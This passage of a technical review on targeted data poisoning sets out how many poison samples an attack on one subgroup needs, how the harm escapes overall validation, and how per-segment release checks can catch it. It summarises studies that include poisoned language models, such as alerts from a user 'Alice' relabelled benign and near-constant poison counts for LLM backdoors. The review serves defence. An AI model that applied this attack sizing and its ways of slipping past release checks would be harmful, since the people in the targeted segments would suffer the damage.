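If each error adds 1 to the loss, then $g$ is 1, and $\Delta L$ is the majority label's lead in the segment plus any extra errors elsewhere. For the ticket seller, the lead is 800. If the model can't fail on the ticket seller's payments without making 500 more errors on other merchants' payments, the attacker needs at least 1,300 poison samples. The majority vote is the special case with no extra errors elsewhere, so it is the attacker's best case.

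Two groups in UCI Adult show how hard it is to guess a segment's vulnerability from its description. Both consist of women in clerical jobs, are similar in size and were classified perfectly by the clean model. The attack needed poison equal to about 7% of the training set (roughly 1,100 records) for women whose relationship status was "not in family", but about 2% (roughly 300 records) for those listed as "unmarried".

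Each segment contained only people on lower incomes. Attacks tended to be easier when a larger share of people with the same attributes had higher incomes, because their labels helped the attacker. But the difficulty still varied widely among segments where this share was between 20% and 30%.

All these counts depend on how good the attack is. Rose, Suya and Evans used a method that first picks a model that fails on the segment, then adds poison to steer training towards it. For one segment, the attack needed 87 poison samples with a good choice of model and 647 with a bad one. The method also works best when the chosen model has low loss on clean data, so part of the correlation may come from the method itself. The inequality above doesn't depend on the method, which makes the finding more convincing. It is less clear whether the finding applies to neural networks, because the study tested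 only linear models.

### Flexible models suffer more

A neural network can bend its boundary around a segment surrounded by other data, so neighbouring segments protect it less than they would with a linear model. *Fragile Giants* demonstrated this on artificial data with two inputs. When one cluster had twice as many flipped labels as clean ones, a linear model's boundary hardly moved because nearby clusters still had correct labels, but a network with two layers and 300 nodes bent its boundary to fit the poisoned cluster.

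They then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on three real datasets, UCI Adult, CivilComments and CelebA. In CivilComments, a model classifies internet comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on whom a comment mentions. In CelebA, the model predicts gender from photographs of celebrities, and the groups depend on features such as age and hair colour. The table shows how much greater the average target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest.

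| Dataset | Models compared | Extra damage at α = 1 | Extra damage at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Linear model and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Four versions of BERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | Three ResNet image networks | 0% | 22% |

Many groups are exceptions to these averages. On CivilComments at α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than the much smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups, but at least as accurate on the other 11.

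Model size affected the damage most in mid-sized groups. One such group had 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. At α = 2, BERT Tiny lost 2 points of accuracy on this group and BERT Medium lost 82. The test set is about half the size of the training set, so it probably contains around 150 such comments, which is enough to rule out chance. For the large groups, the models differed by about 2 points on average. Poisoning did little damage to the smallest groups on any model, averaging 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

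A model's size may matter mainly because larger models are more flexible. In their film-review experiments, Jagielski and colleagues trained the same BERT network in two ways. At α = 2, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 6.1 points when training changed only the last part of the network, and 30.3 points when it changed the whole network.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about size

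Konstantinov and Lampert's limits are worst for small groups. Rose, Suya and Evans found no link between a segment's size and its vulnerability, and *Fragile Giants* found that small groups were the hardest to harm. These results are compatible because the studies measured the amount of poison differently.

Konstantinov and Lampert fix the attacker's share of the whole dataset, and therefore the number of poison samples. The smaller the group, the more poison samples there are per clean record. With 200 poison samples, this ratio, α, is 5 for a segment of 40 clean records but only 0.04 for a segment of 5,000.

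*Fragile Giants* fixed α instead, so small groups received very little poison. It also flipped existing labels, whereas Jagielski and colleagues added records. At α = 2, flipping leaves a third of the segment's labels correct, while adding keeps all the clean records and adds two poison samples for each one. For a group of 40 toxic comments that mention Buddhists, this means 27 flipped labels in a training set of 269,037 comments. The group of 314 gets 209 flipped labels, and a group of 5,541 gets 3,694. Average damage was 48 points in the group of 314 and 79 in the group of 5,541.

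The team's conclusion that attacks on small groups defined by attributes appear infeasible is too strong. A group's size limits how many labels an attacker can flip but not how many records they can add, so they could add 400 to a group of 40. The experiments went no higher than α = 2 on CivilComments and α = 4 on CelebA. The five smallest groups tested on CivilComments also consisted entirely of toxic comments, which are the rarer class. If the clean models already misclassified many of these, there was less accuracy to lose.

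Rose, Suya and Evans counted the poison samples needed for a fixed amount of damage. If that number doesn't depend on a segment's size, a small segment needs a higher α than a large one, which fits the finding in *Fragile Giants*. For an operator, the number of samples is usually more useful than α, because a contributor has no fewer chances to add data when the target is small. A small merchant can therefore still be vulnerable even if attacks on small groups fail at a fixed α.

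Even a small number of poison samples can be enough to lower a segment's accuracy if the model separates that segment well. In the most extreme case in the 2019 workshop paper, 78 poison samples reduced accuracy to nearly zero on a cluster with 47 training records.

### When the model can see who belongs to a segment

*Fragile Giants* also compared groups that made up about 3% of the training data. The largest model lost up to 80 points on such a group in UCI Adult, about 35 in CivilComments and about 25 in CelebA. The paper attributes these differences to how directly the data identifies the group. UCI Adult lists the defining attributes as inputs, while in CivilComments a few words in a comment reveal the group, and in CelebA the model has to infer it from the pixels.

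This is consistent with separation being important, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the datasets also differ in their tasks, models and number of records. A better test would use the same data twice, once with the group's name among the inputs and once without.

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two language models to classify computer-security alerts as malicious or benign. Each alert included a user's name. The poison, about a tenth of the training data, consisted of malicious alerts from a user called Alice, labelled "benign". Both poisoned models classified every malicious alert from Alice in the test as benign. Without the poison, Llama-3.1-8B had misclassified 20% of them and Qwen3-4B 71%.

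The poisoned models had probably learned to call every alert benign, whoever it came from. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B never called Alice's alerts benign and was right on 17.3% of the ordinary test alerts, which is what it would score by calling every alert malicious if 17.3% of them were. In that case, calling every alert benign would score 82.7%, which is exactly what both models scored after poisoning. Karlsen and Eilertsen report no separate result for malicious alerts from other users, so the experiment isn't good evidence that the harm was confined to Alice.

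### Predicting vulnerability without an attack

An operator would like to know which segments are at risk before an attack. The closest recent work, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), deals with single inputs. They trained 100 models on clean CIFAR-10 data and tested each model on every test image after each of 40 passes through the training data. An image's score was the share of its 4,000 tests in which the model classified it correctly.

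They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class, mostly using Witches' Brew and poison equal to 1% of the training set. For planes, the attack succeeded on 47% of the highest-scoring images and 94% of the lowest-scoring ones. The model misclassifies some low-scoring images even without poison, which exaggerates the gap. But the gap remained large among planes that the finished model recognised with over 98% confidence. Attacks meant to get these classified as birds succeeded on 47% of those with very high scores and 91% of those with somewhat lower scores. The model's behaviour during training therefore revealed differences in risk that its final confidence did not.

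The score was most useful when the attacker had little poison. For pictures of dogs, the success rates were 96% and 99% with poison equal to 1% of the training set, but 26% and 66% with poison equal to 0.1%.

The score is a weaker predictor for typical images. Among 200 images chosen at random from one class, its correlation with the success of Witches' Brew was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for another attack. The score also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and 500 training images per class. One attack succeeded on 66% of the highest-scoring images and 25% of the lowest-scoring ones, the reverse of what the score predicts. Xu and colleagues think the model had too few images per class to learn the classes properly. If so, the score may also fail for small segments, which have few records.

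Xu and colleagues also measured how far a single training step must move a clean model's parameters before the model gives the attacker's answer for an image. A shorter distance usually meant an easier attack. This resembles the finding by Rose, Suya and Evans, since both measures depend on how close the clean model is to one that fails. An operator could average either of Xu and colleagues' measures over a segment, but they did not test this use. The operator would also need a model trained on clean data, and may not have one if the training set is already poisoned.

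### Poison counts in language models

A segment may not become safer as the total amount of training data grows. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published evidence of this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. As Karlsen and Eilertsen summarise it, an attack needs about the same number of poisoned documents however large the model is and however much clean data it trains on. If the clean data grows twentyfold, the share an attacker has to poison falls to about a twentieth of what it was.

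Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, so applying their result to segments is an inference. A backdoor's trigger is normally very rare in clean data, so adding more clean data does almost nothing to counteract the poison. But a merchant's clean records contain whatever identifies that merchant, along with the correct labels.

The majority vote suggests that more correct records of a merchant's own, or of customers very similar to its own, would protect it, but that growth in the rest of the platform would hardly help. If the payment company grows from 100 merchants to 10,000 while the ticket seller still has 1,000 payments, the attacker still needs 801 poison samples, but these now make up about 0.008% of the data instead of 0.8%. If the ticket seller's own business grows tenfold in the same proportions, the attacker needs 8,001.

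## Why overall validation accuracy misses the damage

On a platform with 10,000 merchants, the ticket seller would account for 0.01% of payments, so errors on its payments would barely change a score computed over all merchants' payments. Overall accuracy, the most common aggregate metric, averages the accuracy inside and outside the segment, so an attack's effect on it is easy to calculate.

### Overall loss as a weighted average

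A model's overall error rate is its error rate inside the segment multiplied by the segment share, $w$, plus its error rate outside the segment multiplied by $1-w$. Let $e_{in}$ and $e_{out}$ be the clean model's two error rates, and $e'_{in}$ and $e'_{out}$ the poisoned model's. The loss of overall accuracy is then:

$$w(e'_{in} - e_{in}) + (1-w)(e'_{out} - e_{out}) = wT + (1-w)C$$

Here $w$ is the segment's share of the test records, which can differ from its share of the training data. In the merchant example, $w$ is 1%. If $T$ is 40 points and $C$ is zero, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points, from 90% to 89.6%.

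A fall that small could easily be luck. Suppose the company tests the old model on 10,000 payments and the new one on another 10,000. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance variation, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.896 \times 0.104}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0043$$

The fall is therefore about one standard error. But about 100 of the payments in each test set belong to the ticket seller, and accuracy on those falls from 90% to 50%. The standard error there is larger, at 5.8 points, but the fall is nearly seven times that. Scoring the ticket seller's payments separately makes the harm visible in the same test data, although the result would be much less certain for a merchant with only a handful of test records.

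Testing both models on the same payments removes the variation that comes from using different test sets, but randomness in training can still change the results. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), two copies of a text classifier, trained on the same clean data with different random seeds, disagreed on 9.5% of 1,065 decisions. If the fraud model varies as much, about 950 of its 10,000 decisions will change each time the company retrains it. If each change is as likely to fix an error as to cause one, the total number of errors typically varies by about 31. The attack adds 40 errors, which is hard to tell from an unlucky training run. Among the ticket seller's 100 payments, the typical variation is only about 3 errors.

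### Collateral damage and the release check

Many published attacks would be easier to notice than this one because they also lower accuracy somewhat outside the segment. In the attacks on CIFAR-10 clusters by Jagielski and colleagues, target damage averaged 61.6 points and collateral damage averaged 1.3 points. Each of the 100 clusters held about 1% of the data, so overall accuracy fell by about 1.9 points, two thirds of which was collateral damage. The table gives the same calculation for the three large networks, using the average of the five worst-hit clusters at α = 1 and a segment share of 1%.

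| Dataset and network | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) | Overall loss (points) | Part due to collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 61.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 68% |
| UTKFace, VGG-16 | 38.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 88% |
| IMDB, BERT | 12.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 80% |

A fall of 1.9 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is nearly four standard errors, so an operator with a clean model to compare against would have good reason to investigate. Without the collateral damage, the fall would have been 0.6 points, only slightly more than one standard error. Jagielski and colleagues call their attacks "extremely stealthy", but how hard an attack is to detect from overall accuracy depends on how little harm it does elsewhere.

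Whether overall accuracy reveals an attack also depends on how large a fall the operator tolerates. If the payment company blocks only new models whose overall accuracy is more than 0.5 points below the old one's, the attack on the ticket seller gets through. The model could even get every payment wrong for a merchant with less than 0.5% of the payments without triggering the check. Tightening the limit to 0.1 points would catch the attack on the ticket seller more often, but with 10,000 test payments per model, it would also block about 40% of new models that are exactly as good as the old ones.

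Damage to a larger segment is easier to notice in overall accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues tried between 50 and 400 clusters and note that with too few, the effect on overall accuracy may become noticeable. Region sizes can vary widely. In Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a dataset of satellite images for recognising land use, 38.72% of the training images come from the Americas, 30.27% from Europe and only 2.23% from Oceania, according to *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026). If a test set has the same proportions, a 5-point loss in the Americas lowers overall accuracy by 1.9 points, as much as an 87-point loss in Oceania.

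### When other customers' gains hide the loss

Companies usually retrain a model because they have more data or a better method, so a new version is often more accurate for most customers. If accuracy for the other 99 merchants rises by just over 0.4 points, it cancels the ticket seller's 40-point loss and overall accuracy stays at 90%. This gain is a negative $C$ in the identity. A similar offset occurred in one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, where the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 2.9 points and accuracy elsewhere rose by 0.29, so overall accuracy went up slightly. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

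Research that involves no attacker provides firmer evidence. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) trained models to recognise species in photographs from 14 kinds of habitat, such as desert and taiga. Standard training gave 58.8% accuracy overall and 53.1% in the worst habitat. One of their other methods, which also used each photograph's location, raised overall accuracy to 65.2% but reached only 47.0% in its worst habitat. Since no habitat scored below 53.1% before, at least one must have lost about 6 points while the average rose by more than 6. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

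Choosing a model by overall accuracy can also mean rejecting one that is much more accurate in the worst region. In Crasto and Rolf's experiments on FMoW, standard training reached 67.1% accuracy overall and 47.6% in the worst region. Their best method for the worst region reached 55.8% there and 66.6% overall. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would choose standard training, gaining half a point overall but losing 8 points in the worst region.

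In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network on the same satellite images. With standard training, its accuracy was 46.7% overall and 30.7% in the worst region. Their own method raised overall accuracy by 3.5 points but worst-region accuracy by only 0.8. Three of the existing methods they tested were slightly more accurate than standard training overall but one or two points less accurate in the worst region. Worst-region accuracy varied by nearly that much between training runs, so these three results are only suggestive.

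Differences between regions can be far larger than this. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (2026) tested how well a model called SpectralGPT could find land where the crop had changed from one year to the next. Its F1 score, which combines the share of changes it found with the share of its detections that were right, was above 83 out of 100 in Minnesota and 18.7 in California. All the models did worst in California, so the cause is probably the region itself. A more accurate model isn't necessarily more consistent across regions. *GeoBS* (2025) compared two satellite-image models and found that the one with almost consistently higher accuracy also had much stronger geographic bias.

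### Segments that are missing or unrecorded

A test set can't reveal harm to a segment it doesn't contain. If a merchant has a share $w$ of the payments, a random test set of $n$ payments includes none of the merchant's with probability $(1-w)^n$. FMoW has a catch-all region called "Other", with 0.05% of the training images. A random test set of 1,000 images would have about a 61% chance of containing none from it. Even a worst-region score may exclude such a group, and the standard evaluation that Jiang and colleagues used leaves out "Other". Excluding it is sensible because a score based on a few images is mostly noise, but it means an attack on that group wouldn't affect the published result.

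Often the test set does include the segment, but nobody has marked which records belong to it. In medical imaging, this problem is called hidden stratification, a term from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The paper's clearest example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it, was 0.87. But the dataset's labels didn't show which patients already had a chest drain, the usual treatment.

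A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. After the radiologist labelled the test images for drains, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk.

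Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in hip fractures. A model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Those 38 are 6% of the total, so the 8-point shortfall lowers the overall figure by about half a point. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking out such subsets in the test data and describes testing on them as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

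Keeping merchant names with the test records avoids this problem for merchants, but not for every target. The k-means clusters that Jagielski and colleagues attacked don't correspond to any recorded attribute. If an operator split the results by region, damage to one cluster could be spread thinly over several regions. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the natural failures that matter to doctors also don't always match the attributes developers have available.

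The operator can also cluster the test records and look for clusters with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one possible reason. Training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as differences between scanners, so its internal representations may not separate the images by the feature that causes the errors.

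### Validation data from the poisoned pool

The discussion so far has assumed that the validation labels are correct. But when the training and validation sets are drawn from the same pool, poisoned examples can end up in both, and a model that has learned the poison then scores higher on the poisoned validation examples.

Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 payments that look like the ticket seller's, all labelled "fraud", and the company sets aside a tenth of the pool for validation. The validation set then has about 100 genuine ticket payments, 90 legitimate and 10 fraudulent, and about 100 poison samples. A clean model that approves every ticket payment gets 90 of the 200 right. A poisoned model that refuses every one gets 110 right, because it matches the labels on all the poison samples and the 10 real frauds. The poisoned model scores 10 percentage points higher for the ticket seller, even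 though it would be wrong on 90% of the seller's real payments, so scoring each merchant separately doesn't help in this case. Engineers who use the validation set to decide when to stop training would also tend to keep the version that had learned the poison best.

The wrong labels needn't come from an attacker. Engineers want to know a model's accuracy on corrected test labels, but in practice they see only its accuracy on the original ones, according to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). A fairness check can also go wrong if label errors are more common in one group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) considers a classifier whose true and false positive rates, measured on faulty labels, are the same for two groups. It proves that if the groups have different rates of label error, the classifier's true and false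 positive rates can't both match across the groups on the correct labels, unless the classifier is no better than guessing.

Wrong test labels distort measurements most for small groups. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) left each model unchanged, flipped up to 30% of its test labels at random, and measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. In every dataset, this error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed this error by at least 20%. Adebayo and colleagues spread their flips over all the groups, whereas an attacker would concentrate them in one segment.

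Picking out clean validation records by hand is unreliable. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) tested how well people and existing automated methods could find clean images in a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, and people missed many of the poisoned ones. According to *SAGE* (2026), the same study found that five typical defences that depend on a clean reference set stopped working when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. A trusted test set avoids the problem only if its records and labels come from somewhere the attacker can't reach. For payments, that might mean confirming a sample of transactions with the cardholders.

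### The chest X-ray study

In the medical experiment closest to a subpopulation attack, the validation data was poisoned as well as the training data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used 26,684 chest X-rays that radiologists had checked for signs of pneumonia. On average, each model had 18,507 images for training, 2,657 for validation and 5,520 for testing.

The researchers attacked one group of patients at a time by changing some of the group's labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding". The 17 groups were the two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. They flipped from 0 to 100% of each group's pneumonia labels, in seven steps. They poisoned the training and validation sets but left the test set clean, and trained five models for each setting. Their main measure was the miss rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model classifies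 as healthy.

To compare groups, they defined a vulnerability score, $\nu$. They took the group's miss rate minus the overall miss rate, $d$, and fitted a curve to show how it changed with the share of flipped labels, $r$:

$$d(r) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + \nu r)}}$$

Here $a$ sets the starting level and $\nu$ determines how steeply the curve rises. A positive $\nu$ means the group did increasingly badly compared with patients overall as the attacker flipped more labels. The value of $\nu$ can't be converted into percentage points of damage to the group. It compares the group with the overall result instead of with a clean model. Kulkarni and colleagues also don't explain how they fitted negative differences to a curve that lies between 0 and 1.

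Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group, with a score of 3.85, and those aged 40 to 60 were the least, with 0.94. Two other network types gave the same order. Women scored slightly higher than men (3.91 against 3.59), but men scored higher on the other networks. The team left out patients over 80 because the test set had only 50 images of them. Smaller groups were clearly more vulnerable on two alternative measures, with rank correlations of about −0.9, but $\nu$ itself showed no clear relationship with group size.

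The harm often spread to similar patients. When the attack targeted patients aged 60 to 80, they scored 2.54 and the 40-to-60 group scored 1.74. When it targeted male patients under 20, they scored 3.16 and female patients of the same age scored 2.45. Poisoning the labels of female patients under 20 left their own score at −0.18 but raised the score of male patients of that age to 1.99. The test set had only 137 images of these female patients, so the result may be partly noise. If it is real, someone who checked only the group with the false labels would have missed the harm.

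Most of the bias carried over to other hospitals' patients. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the poisoned models on about 191,000 X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and 231,000 from MIMIC. For the attack on women, the score was 3.18 on CheXpert and 3.12 on MIMIC, compared with 3.91 on the original test set. For patients aged 60 to 80, the score hardly changed, although they make up about 40% of the outside datasets and only 23% of the original one. The bias against patients under 20 seemed to vanish, with scores of −0.87 and −0.08. Neither outside dataset contains children, so an evaluation on more than 400,000 images from other sources would have missed the harm to the most vulnerable age group.

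Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks "undetectable" in their paper's subtitle, meaning that the group's performance fell while overall performance held steady. They didn't test any defences, but they recommend analysing subgroups, which is how they found the harm.

Harm to a small group is easier to miss in overall performance than the same harm to a large group. The identity also applies to miss rates if $w$ is the group's share of pneumonia cases. Women make up 41% of the test images. If their share of pneumonia cases is similar and the miss rate for men stays the same, a 20-point rise in the miss rate for women adds about 8 points to the overall rate. Kulkarni and colleagues found no statistically significant overall change with 75% of women's pneumonia labels flipped, but they used only five models per setting, so a real change could have failed to reach significance. Patients under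 20 make up 7.5% of the test images, so under the same assumptions, a 20-point rise for them would add only about 1.5 points, which an operator could easily overlook.

Checking subgroups can also miss the damage, depending on the metric and the comparison used. In the same study, with 75% of the labels flipped, the miss rate for patients under 20 rose significantly, but the AUC for that group did not change significantly. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, and a model can rank them well but still place too many sick ones below the cut-off for a diagnosis. With half the labels flipped, the miss rate for patients under 20 was still about 4 points below the overall rate, so a check that only looked for groups doing worse than average would have passed the model. Comparing each group with its own earlier results could reveal a decline that such a check misses.

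Such false labels also arise without an attacker, for instance when doctors underdiagnose a disease in patients who receive poorer care. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, imitated this by changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones for a disadvantaged group in seven datasets. They too altered the training and validation data and kept the test data clean. They concluded that false labels can harm a group far more than having few records in the training set does, especially when other inputs reveal who belongs to the group.

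### Deferred poisoning

Some poisoning attacks pass validation without relying on the affected segment being small. *Deferred Poisoning*, by He, Tian and colleagues, describes an attack that makes tiny changes to the training images so that the finished model works normally on clean images but fails on slightly noisy ones. Training brings the loss on each image as low as usual, but the loss rises much more steeply when the image changes slightly. The attacker needs access to the whole training set, far more than an ordinary contributor has.

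On TinyImageNet, one network was 72% accurate with or without the poison, yet the smallest change to an image that could fool it shrank by about two thirds. The attack was much easier to notice on CIFAR-10, where VGG-16's accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 75%, a drop that almost any release check would catch. Random noise lowered the poisoned model's accuracy to 45%, compared with 80% for the clean model. The tests with natural noise by He and colleagues were on CIFAR-10, where overall accuracy had already revealed the attack.

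When the attack works as intended, both $T$ and $C$ are close to zero on clean test images in every segment. Splitting the score by region therefore wouldn't reveal the damage, but adding noise to the test images would. The harm could still fall mainly on one region if its images were noisier than the rest, perhaps because of fog or older cameras, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

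## Finding damage by measuring each segment

Adding noise to the test images exposes deferred poisoning, but most published attacks on segments lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. An operator can find that damage by measuring accuracy separately for each segment on correctly labelled records. The main difficulty is getting enough such records for every segment.

### A release check for every merchant

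Suppose the payment company retrains its fraud model every month and wants to protect all 100 merchants. It first builds a trusted test set for each one, for example by picking past payments at random and asking the cardholders whether they made them. It keeps these payments out of the training data. Before looking at any results, it decides how large a drop in accuracy it will tolerate at a single merchant and how strong the evidence has to be. It then runs the new model and the last accepted model on the same payments and measures the change in accuracy for each merchant. It releases the new model only if the average change and the change at the worst-hit merchant are both acceptable.

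The company should set these limits in advance because engineers who want to release a model can easily find a reason to excuse one bad result.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss gradual damage. If the limit is a 5-point drop, an attacker could lower the ticket seller's accuracy by 3 points a month. After ten months it would be 30 points lower, and no release would have failed the check. To prevent this, the company can compare every version with the same trusted old model, or set a minimum accuracy for each merchant.

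### How many records the check needs

Suppose the model is normally right on $p_0 = 90\%$ of a merchant's payments, and the company wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to $p_1 = 80\%$. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. The company also accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It uses a one-sided test, which looks only for falls. The normal approximation gives the number of records:

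$$n = \left( \frac{z_\alpha \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1} \right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for a 20% risk of missing the fall. The result is about 69 records.

That is enough for one merchant. If the company tests 100 merchants this way, it can expect about five false alarms per release, and if the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, so each merchant's test has a risk of 0.05% instead of 5%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the results are independent. This raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.291 and the requirement to about 176 records per merchant.

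Exact calculations with the binomial distribution give somewhat higher numbers: 78 records for a single merchant and a little over 200 each for 100 merchants. All these figures depend on the normal accuracy of 90% being known. If the company had to estimate it from a separate sample of the same size, even the test of a single merchant would need about 157 records for each model. Running both models on the same payments reduces this to about 91 payments, if exactly one model is right on 15% of them.

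The next table gives the exact chance of an alarm with 100 trusted records per merchant, again treating 90% as known.

| Accuracy after the attack | Testing one merchant (alarm at 16 errors) | Testing 100 merchants (alarm at 22 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 43% | 4% |
| 80% | 87% | 35% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 97% |
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With 100 records per merchant, the company will therefore notice a collapse like the ticket seller's but will probably miss a modest decline.

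### Making the records go further

The company can reuse trusted records by running each new model on payments from earlier months. If it confirms 15 payments per merchant each month, it has 180 for each merchant after a year. The older payments are useful only while they resemble the merchant's current business. If the ticket seller has since started selling festival passes, last year's payments don't show how the model treats sales of those passes.

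Averaging past monthly results is riskier because it can hide a recent fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% this month, the three-month average falls only to 86.7%. With 100 records a month and the Bonferroni correction, a test on all three months' records would detect the fall less than 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a test on the latest month alone.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the best-known of the less strict corrections, limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest evidence and relaxes the standard further down the list. The strongest result still has to meet the Bonferroni standard unless several others are also strong. The procedure therefore helps when many merchants have lost accuracy, but very little when an attacker has harmed only one.

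Testing in two rounds reduces the number of records further. In the first round, the company tests 102 records per merchant at the 5% level. If there is one real victim, about six merchants fail, five of them by chance. The company then collects 152 new records for each of the six and applies the Bonferroni correction to six tests instead of 100. The two rounds catch a 10-point fall about 81% of the time and use about 11,100 records, compared with 17,600 for a single round.

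The second round needs new records because the first round picked out merchants whose results were unusually poor by chance, as well as real victims. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) warns that using the same data to find groups and to evaluate them overstates the evidence. Small groups are a particular problem because they are hard to measure and easy to discover by chance.

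Bi and colleagues also describe partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small group towards the overall average. Suppose a merchant has 20 trusted records and the model gets 12 right, or 60%. If the overall average is 90% and the company gives it the same weight as 80 records, its estimate for the merchant is 84%. Partial pooling prevents many false alarms, but it would also hide a real attack on a small merchant.

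### Groups that nobody listed

Testing each merchant by name can miss damage to segments that match no recorded attribute, such as Jagielski and colleagues' clusters. Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar records on which a model makes many errors. Domino, one of the best known, uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers. It then groups images with similar lists, similar true labels and similar predictions from the model under test.

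In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They left the true labels out of the grouping, so false labels could not have distorted it, but measuring accuracy still requires correct labels. They formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on 22,281 others, which avoids the problem that Bi and colleagues describe.

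Accuracy in the 15 discovered groups ranged from 61% to 92%. In groups based on recorded attributes, such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray, it ranged from about 80% to 95%. But the worst discovered group consisted almost entirely of images that the model had classified as showing an enlarged heart. The method groups images partly by the model's answers, so a group like this can appear with any model that gives many false positives, and it may not correspond to any kind of patient.

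The second-worst group, with 76% accuracy, contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggested that the model was using the device as a clue. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on this group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images known to show pacemakers. There were only 200 of these images, so the gain could be due to chance. Other groups remained unexplained. For example, two groups of images taken from the side had similar recorded attributes, but the model was 91% accurate on one and 85% on the other.

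In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on datasets where they already knew which groups the model failed on. For each known group, they took the best-matching discovered group and checked its ten most typical images. The table shows the percentage of these images that belonged to the known group when the methods were applied to ordinary neural networks.

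| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 53 | 34 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| CelebA (faces) | 61 | 55 | 60 | 25 | 20 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 75 | 64 | 40 | 7 | 12 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits to add up) | 44 | 33 | 55 | 0 | 5 |

Judging a group by its ten most typical images can overstate how pure it is. On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten belonged to the known group, but only 5% of all the images in its matching groups did. Konforti and colleagues' method scored between 78% and 100% on the top-ten measure. It works only with models that first predict human-readable attributes, such as wing colour, and base their answer on them, so someone has to supply attribute labels.

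K-means did badly in this comparison, but it might do better against an attacker who used k-means to choose the segment. None of these studies tested groups that an attacker had harmed with false labels.

### Whether people can interpret the groups

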